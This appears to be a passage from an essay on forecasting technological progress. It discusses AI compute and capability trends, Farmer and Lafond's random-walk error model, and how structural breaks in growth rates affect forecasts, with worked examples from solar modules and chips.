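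AI has had a burst of rapid growth before. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) found that the computation used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from late 2017. The doubling time was 3.4 months, which is a rate constant of about 2.4 a year, seven times that of Moore's law. OpenAI acknowledged that past trends can't show how long growth will continue, but it saw good reasons to prepare for much more of it.

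The next record-setting models fell below the trend. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, used only about twice as much computation as AlphaGo Zero had about two and a half years earlier. At the old rate, it would have used about 500 times as much. Growth then resumed at a slower pace. Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-3, GPT-4 and Grok 4 imply a doubling about every five and a half months from 2020 to 2023 and every six months from 2023 to 2025. From AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, the doubling time averaged about eight months.

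The points from 2012 to 2017 fitted a straight line well, and that line covered far more doublings than today's AI trends do. But the growth started from a very low base. AlexNet was trained on two gaming graphics cards, and developers could quickly multiply their computing power by buying more chips and learning to use them together. They couldn't keep up that rate once training runs cost millions of dollars. In retrospect, the years up to 2017 were a long rate spike, and the line itself would not have shown when the spike was about to end.

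### Step, spike or artefact

Measurement problems could explain part of the 2024 speed-up, but hardly all of it. In December 2024, o1 scored 143 on Epoch's index, while the best new model without reasoning scored 135. Both were scored on largely the same kinds of test at the same time, so a gradual change in the tests can't have produced the gap. At least the jump in level was real for the skills these tests measure.

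The faster growth since then is harder to classify. It has lasted about two years, long enough to matter for any forecast but much too short to separate a lasting rate step from a spike. Popst, a commenter on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, suggests that the acceleration may be temporary because AI companies are scaling up methods that started from very low baselines but are expensive to expand. The same mechanism ended the fast growth in computation. Popst also notes that the index sped up at least 18 months before AI coding tools began to help researchers much. If so, the feedback from better AI to faster research can't have caused the change in 2024, although it could sustain the higher rate later.

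The most cautious description is therefore a jump in level followed by a rate spike of unknown length, and it applies mainly to programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check. Calling the spike a rate step would require a reason to think the source of the extra growth will last. The size of the change is also disputable, because it depends on whether the slow year after GPT-4 counts as normal. The index grew about twice as fast after April 2024 as it had between December 2021 and April 2024, but hardly faster than it had before the slow year.

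If spending on reasoning methods levels off, the index might fall back from 14 points a year towards 6 or 8. With lasting shocks and a K of 4.6, confirming the change would again take about three years of slower growth, and forecasters would have to choose a rate long before then.

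## What changing rates do to forecasts

A forecaster who can't yet tell whether a growth rate has changed can still estimate how wrong a forecast is likely to be. If the rate is fixed, we can calculate how the likely error grows with the length of the forecast. Lasting changes in the rate make the error grow faster, so they matter little over five years and a great deal over thirty.

### Errors when the rate is fixed

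Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, describe a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost, y, changes by the drift μ, which is the average yearly change, plus a random shock n:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

The drift corresponds to the rate constant g and is negative when costs fall. The shocks are permanent and average zero, and their standard deviation is the volatility, K. To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost, average the yearly changes over the past m years, and assume this average will continue.

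For a forecast t years ahead, the expected squared error in y is

K²(t + t²/m)

apart from a correction for small samples. The K²t part comes from shocks that haven't happened yet. They partly cancel, so their sum grows only as fast as √t, but they would cause errors even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The K²t²/m part comes from misjudging the drift. Past shocks typically throw the estimate off by K/√m, and the forecast repeats this mistake every year, so after t years it is off by tK/√m. The two parts are equal when t equals m. In a forecast that reaches further ahead than the data go back, most of the expected squared error comes from the slope.

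With K = 0.15, the value for solar modules, and 16 years of data, the typical error is a factor of 1.8 after ten years, 2.7 after twenty and 4.0 after thirty. These errors are large, but the forecast remains useful because the trend grows faster than the error. A cost that falls at 0.10 a year drops by a factor of 2.7 after ten years, 7.4 after twenty and 20 after thirty.

### What jumps add

Suppose each year has a 20% chance of a spike or nadir, which raises or lowers that year's change by 0.10. This adds 0.2 × 0.10², or 0.002, to the variance of the yearly changes and raises K from 0.15 to about 0.157. The forecast error still follows the same formula. Spikes that last several years add more to the variance of the error, because bad years then tend to follow bad years, but over periods much longer than the spikes, the part that comes from future shocks is still proportional to t. A forecaster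 who has measured K on a long record that includes typical spikes has already allowed for them.

Lasting steps behave differently. Let them arrive at random, q per year on average, with sizes that average zero and have a standard deviation of s. A step that arrives u years into the forecast changes the rate for the remaining t − u years, so it shifts the final value of y by its size times t − u. Squaring this and adding up over all possible arrival dates gives an extra squared error of

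q s² t³ / 3

Steps during the years of data also add forecast error, because the estimated drift then mixes old rates with the current one. A step u years ago leaves a fraction (m − u)/m of the data at the old rate. The same kind of sum adds a further q s² m t² / 3 to the expected squared error.

The table uses q = 0.1, which means about one step per decade, and s = 0.05, which makes a typical step half the size of solar's growth rate. K is 0.15 and m is 16, as before.

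| Years ahead | Squared error from shocks and estimated drift | Added by future steps | Added by steps during the data | Typical error without steps | Typical error with all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.13 | Factor of 1.8 | Factor of 2.1 |
| 20 | 1.01 | 0.67 | 0.53 | Factor of 2.7 | Factor of 4.4 |
| 30 | 1.94 | 2.25 | 1.20 | Factor of 4.0 | Factor of 10 |

At ten years, future steps add about a quarter as much uncertainty to a forecast as shocks and the estimated drift combined. At twenty years they add two-thirds as much, and at thirty they add more than the other two combined.

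These values of q and s are illustrative, but they aren't extreme. In Burg and Ausubel's two-phase fit, the growth rate of chip density fell once in 54 years, from 0.49 to 0.25. That single step gives a q s² about four times the table's, because s is squared. However, one event is a poor basis for estimating how often such steps happen.

The t³ term also assumes that the rate has no tendency to return to an average. With these numbers, the rate would typically drift 0.16 from its starting value in a century, which is more than solar's entire growth rate. If each change instead brings a new rate scattered around a fixed average, the steps amount to long spikes. The error they add grows like t³ at first, but only in proportion to t once the forecast covers many changes.

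### Hindcasts of 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula on past data. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar modules to industrial chemicals and beer, and kept the 53 that showed statistically significant improvement. For each year of each record, they estimated the drift using only the last five yearly changes, then forecast every later year up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in all. They chose the five-year window to allow many tests rather than to get the best forecasts.

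Farmer and Lafond divided each forecast error by the technology's own estimated volatility, so that they could compare a volatile technology such as computer memory with a more stable one such as PVC. For forecasts of up to twenty years, the squared errors grew nearly in proportion to t + t²/m, where t is the length of the forecast. They also found little evidence of heavy tails, meaning more extreme errors than their error distribution predicts. Rare, enormous jumps would have produced such errors.

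Forecast errors fell as the window grew from 4 years to 16, roughly as the formula predicts for a constant drift. If growth rates changed often, old data would soon become misleading, and a short window would eventually give smaller errors than a long one.

Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends break. They point to several clear examples in their own records, and their hindcasts include whatever errors those breaks caused. They conclude that breaks are "not so large and so common as to over-ride our ability to forecast". Their results are the best evidence against Niazi's claim that past growth does not predict future growth, because in these records it did, with errors whose size a forecaster could have estimated in advance.

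The one systematic error was in forecasts more than 11 years ahead, where progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted. There are fewer data at that range, but one would expect this if nadirs and downward steps were somewhat more common than upward ones, or if some technologies were approaching a limit.

Using 33 years of data, Farmer and Lafond also predicted in 2015 that solar modules would keep getting about 10% cheaper each year, with a 5% chance that they would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. The trend implied a 2024 price of about 36 cents per watt, in 2024 money. Actual prices were roughly 10 to 30 cents, depending on the market and the index, which is below the middle of the forecast but within its range.

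### Breaks that the hindcasts could hide

Farmer and Lafond excluded 13 technologies that didn't improve, including crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose steeply. That makes sense in a study of improvement, but they judged improvement on the whole record, including the years they then forecast, which a forecaster in the past couldn't have done. A technology that got cheaper for ten years and then more expensive for ten would probably have been excluded, even though this is exactly the kind of case where extrapolation fails.

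The records are also short, many of them only 10 to 20 years. A twenty-year forecast from five yearly changes needs at least 26 years of data, and only nine of the 53 technologies have that many, going by the record lengths that Farmer and Lafond list. The longest record, for American milk production, supplies nearly half of all the twenty-year forecasts, though Farmer and Lafond report that giving every technology equal weight doesn't change the results much. So the evidence is thinnest for long-range forecasts, where lasting steps cause the largest errors.

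A more technical problem concerns the size of the errors. The observed squared errors grew at the right pace but were about twice as large as the simple random walk predicts. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each year's shock carry over into the next:

nₜ = vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

Here the v's are independent shocks and θ is the share of each shock that carries over. When they estimated θ directly from the records, the average was about 0.25, which made the predicted errors too small. They then found that a value of 0.63 best matched the forecast errors.

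Yearly averaging can explain part of this carry-over. If prices follow a plain random walk but the records give yearly averages, the averaging alone produces a θ of about 0.27, almost exactly the direct estimate. The rest has no such simple explanation. Lasting steps are one possible explanation, because after a step, several years in a row fall on the same side of the old average, which looks like carry-over.

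By Farmer and Lafond's approximate formula, raising θ from 0.25 to 0.63 increases the squared error by roughly a quarter at both ten and twenty years. With a five-year window, the steps in the earlier example would increase it by 19% at ten years and 37% at twenty. The adjustment to θ could therefore include the effect of steps of that size.

But lasting changes in the growth rate probably aren't the main reason the short forecasts were worse than expected. The lower θ fits worst for forecasts of one to six years, where such steps add least, only about 2% at one year. At longer range, the lower θ is just about compatible with the data.

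The finding about windows is similarly less decisive than it looks. With steps, a longer window reduces the effect of noise but lets in more outdated data. The two effects balance when

m = (K/s) √(3/q)

which comes to about 16 years in the example. So the errors would have fallen up to a 16-year window even with a step every decade. They would have fallen more slowly, though. Lengthening the window from 12 years to 16 should reduce the squared error of a ten-year forecast by 11% if there are no steps and by 2% if there are. Few of the records are long enough to show such a difference clearly.

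The hindcasts can rule out bigger steps. If steps came once a decade and were three times as large, the squared error at twenty years would be more than four times what the model without steps predicts, and it would grow at a visibly different pace. So the growth rate of a typical technology does not seem to go through frequent large changes. Frequent modest changes are possible, but nobody has tested thirty-year forecasts on enough technologies to know their combined effect.

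### Tying the growth rate to production

A forecaster might do better by predicting the growth rate from something that drives it. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested the best-known candidate, Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles. For solar modules, the estimated fall is about 23% per doubling.

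Under Wright's law, if cumulative production grows at a rate r, cost falls at r times a constant. For solar, r was 0.32 a year and the constant was 0.38, which gives the observed rate of cost decline, 0.12 a year. If r halved, cost would fall at only 0.06 a year. Changes in production growth would then explain changes in the rate of cost decline, and a forecaster who saw orders falling could predict a slowdown.

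In the hindcasts, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than extending the cost trend, even though Lafond and colleagues gave it the actual future production figures, which no real forecaster would have. A bad year for sales hardly changes the total number of units ever made, so in most records cumulative production rises almost exponentially and the two methods give nearly the same forecast. Wright's law is no less accurate than extending the trend when production grows steadily, but there were too few sharp changes in production to show how much it helps when they occur.

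It also requires that higher production causes lower costs. If people buy more modules because they are cheaper, part of the correlation comes from falling costs raising production, and expanding production would cut costs by less than the law predicts.

The data came from 51 of the original 53 technologies, so this was not an independent confirmation of the earlier results. DNA sequencing was one of the two left out, because it lacked production figures. It had by far the highest volatility in the collection and is one of the clearest examples of a rate spike. Lafond and colleagues also kept the carry-over between shocks, which they say was partly to raise the predicted errors to the observed level.

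### Forecasting breaks that haven't happened

Economists have modelled jumps in growth rates for decades, contrary to Niazi's strongest claim, which is that nobody can. In *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (2006), Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann developed a method that allows for new breaks during the period being forecast. They assume that a series passes through successive regimes, each with its own parameters, and that these parameters all come from one distribution. Past breaks provide information about this distribution, including how long regimes tend to last and how much they differ. The forecast then averages over possible future breaks. The method forecast US Treasury bill rates better than a range of alternatives, including some that ignored breaks.

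For a growth trend, a simple version works like this:

1. Estimate from past breaks how often the rate changes and by how much.
2. Simulate thousands of futures. In each one, start from a plausible current rate and let steps arrive at random.
3. Read the forecast range from the spread of the results.

If upward and downward steps in the growth rate are equally likely, allowing for them widens the forecast's range but leaves its median unchanged. In the solar example, a 95% range for twenty years ahead extends from one-seventh of the median to seven times the median if the rate is fixed, and from about one-eighteenth to eighteen times if the rate can step. If no step occurs, the median is as accurate as before, but the range was much wider than necessary. A company deciding whether to build a factory may find such a wide range useless.

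Changing rates can also greatly alter the probability of a particular outcome. Farmer and Lafond's solar forecast gives a 5% chance that modules will cost at least as much in 2030 as they did in 2013. Adding the example's steps raises that chance to about 13%. The 13% figure is probably too high, because their θ of 0.63 may already account for some of the same breaks.

Estimating how often breaks occur is the difficult part. Treasury bill rates have a long monthly record with several breaks. Most technologies have a few dozen yearly values and one or two arguable breaks, so estimates of their frequency and size would be little better than guesses. A forecaster could pool many technologies, as Farmer and Lafond do for volatility, but that assumes the breaks in one technology resemble those in another. Contrary to Niazi's claim, this still leaves something to model, though he is right that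 it leaves a lot of uncertainty.

### Adjusting after a break

Another approach is to recover quickly from breaks rather than try to predict them. The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry argue that shifts in the average level or trend of a series are the main cause of serious forecast failures. After such a shift, a model fitted to the whole record keeps predicting a return to the old trend, so it misses in the same direction year after year. They recommend simple corrections, such as adding the latest error to the next forecast.

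Farmer and Lafond's random walk starts every forecast from the latest value, so after a level jump the forecast continues from the new level. But the jump also inflates the estimated growth rate. If a quantity suddenly doubles within a 16-year estimation window, the estimated rate rises by 0.69/16, or 0.043 a year. A forecast 20 years ahead is then too high by a factor of 2.4, although the true growth rate never changed.

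The quickest way to adapt to a new rate is to assume that next year's change will equal last year's, which means setting m to 1 in the error formula. A rate step then affects the forecast for only a year, but using a single year's change adds so much noise that the squared error of a ten-year forecast is almost seven times as large as with a 16-year window.

Most forecasters would choose something in between, such as a shorter window or a damped trend, in which the forecast growth rate shrinks by a fixed percentage every year. Damped trends, which Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie introduced in 1985, have done well in forecasting competitions, mostly on business and economic data. The table gives the expected squared error of a twenty-year forecast for a technology as volatile as solar. In the cases with a break, the growth rate changed eight years before the forecast and then stayed at its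 new value.

| Method | No break, rate 0.10 | Rate fell from 0.10 to 0.05 | Rate rose from 0.05 to 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the last 16 years | 1.01 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Average of the last 8 years | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Last year's change only | 9.45 | 9.45 | 9.45 |
| 16-year average, shrinking 2% a year | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.43 |
| 16-year average, shrinking 10% a year | 2.00 | 0.70 | 2.52 |

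The 8-year window contains only data from after the break, but it still does worse than the 16-year window. Eight noisy years give such a poor estimate of the new rate that adding eight years at the old rate improves the forecast. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2007) makes the general point that keeping some data from before a known break can improve a forecast.

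With these two windows, discarding the old data improves the forecast only if the rate has changed by more than half the volatility, K. In the solar example, the change is 0.05 and K is 0.15, so the change is below the threshold of 0.075. Transistor prices have a K of 0.24 and a rate of about 0.50. If that rate halved, the change would be about 0.25, well above the threshold of 0.12. Forecasters should therefore react to an apparent break much sooner for transistors than for solar modules.

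Mild damping slightly reduces forecast error here, even when no break comes. Shrinking the growth rate by 2% a year makes the forecast too low, but it also reduces the error from a badly estimated rate, and the second effect is slightly larger. Shrinking it by 10% a year is meant to guard against a break, but it doubles the squared error if growth continues as before. It also lowers the progress forecast over twenty years from 7.4-fold to 2.2-fold.

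Damping improves a forecast if growth slows but makes it worse if growth speeds up, so it suits a forecaster who believes that slowdowns and limits are more common than spikes in growth. The slight bias in Farmer and Lafond's long-range hindcasts supports a little damping for ordinary technologies, but it doesn't support damping a trend that is already accelerating.

Newer statistical methods haven't removed these trade-offs. Tsai and colleagues found 25 suitable studies of trend extrapolation among some 5,500 search results, and the methods studied included recent hybrids that use machine learning. They concluded that there isn't yet enough evidence to tell whether the hybrids are better than the traditional methods.

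For AI, the choice of window matters less than one might expect from the debate over a break in 2024. Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. From December 2021 to September 2026, a period that includes the slow year after GPT-4, it rose by about 12 points a year, although the earliest scores are rough. Over the next five years, the longer window implies a gain of 61 points and the shorter one a gain of 70. With a K of 4.6 points, the typical error is 15 points for the longer window and 19 for the shorter, both larger than the 9-point gap between the forecasts.

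Those errors are calculated for a fixed rate. If the rate immediately fell back to 7 points a year, the index would gain only 35 points, almost two typical errors below either forecast. A forecaster who thinks such a fall is reasonably likely should use a wider range than the fixed-rate formula gives, whichever window they choose.

### Bottlenecks and the defence of extrapolation

All these methods use only the numbers. Many people prefer to ask what is driving a trend and whether that can continue, as Moore did in 1975. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) advises forecasters to consider carefully the forces behind a historical trend, because extrapolation becomes harder when those forces change substantially.

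Some forecasters argue that reasoning from known causes often makes predictions worse. The causes we can name are usually only some of those at work. Broader forces, such as the money that people will pay for a better product, also push engineers towards a new method when the old one stops improving. Someone who reasons from known causes will tend to see today's bottleneck and miss the way around it, which may not exist yet. On this view, a naive extrapolation is often right even when the people who make it are wrong about why the trend continues.

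The history of chips partly supports this. Modern graphics processors have far more transistors than the maximum Modis expected for microprocessors. In 1975, Moore used inside knowledge to predict nearly the right slope, but he got the date wrong.

Fitting a curve can lead to the same mistake. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) shows that standard fits of S-curves tend to underestimate the ceiling, sometimes even after a technology has covered 30% of the curve. An early slowdown that is only noise looks like an approaching limit. His correction simulates many S-curves, measures how far the fitted ceilings fall short of the true ones, and adjusts the real estimate accordingly.

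Solar power shows how both approaches can fail. Farmer and Lafond compared two predictions of its growth. Extending the historical trend in output suggested that solar would supply 20% of all energy consumption by 2027. The International Energy Agency's high-renewables scenario had solar panels supplying 16% of electricity by 2050. In 2024, solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity and a much smaller share of its total energy. The extrapolation was far too fast, and the scenario now looks far too slow. Output kept growing rapidly, but its percentage growth rate declined as the industry grew. Farmer and Lafond had cautioned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend.

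More recently, Wagenvoort tried to include this slowdown in forecasts without guessing its cause. He compiled 120 historical records of technologies spreading through society and used their common patterns to forecast new ones. In tests on past data, his forecast ranges contained the outcomes about as often as they should. His median forecast for solar in 2050 is around 80 petawatt-hours a year, about as much as all the useful energy the world consumes today.

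The uncertainty is very large. The thesis gives a 90% range of 13 to 470 petawatt-hours, a factor of 36. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026), a working paper on the same method, gives 18 to 290, a factor of 16. Even well-tested methods therefore leave room for judgement about how wide a forecast should be. The width, like Farmer and Lafond's θ, comes partly from calibration, since the thesis adjusts its ranges to fit the errors of past forecasts.

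Whether extrapolation has a good record also depends on which trends one counts. People remember Moore's law because it lasted, but other extrapolations have fared worse. *Making AI Inevitable* recounts how the historian Henry Adams started from the doubling of coal output, extended the pattern to human thought, and in 1909 expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. More ordinary trends break too. Spain's economy grew by more than 3% a year for a decade before 2008, then took about nine years to return to its 2008 level.

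Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts are more useful than either kind of anecdote because they cover failures as well as successes among improving technologies. They justify using the past growth rate as a starting point for forecasts about ten years ahead. They don't show that a forecaster should ignore a specific obstacle, because the method included no information about such obstacles.

An argument from a bottleneck is strongest when the forecast is about the thing the bottleneck limits, and much weaker when it is about a broader goal that engineers can reach by other means. Chipmakers found no way around the heat limit on clock speeds, for example, but they could still raise total computing power by adding cores. Forecasters who expected the heat limit to end the rise in clock speeds were right, but it did not stop supercomputers from getting faster, as some might have inferred.
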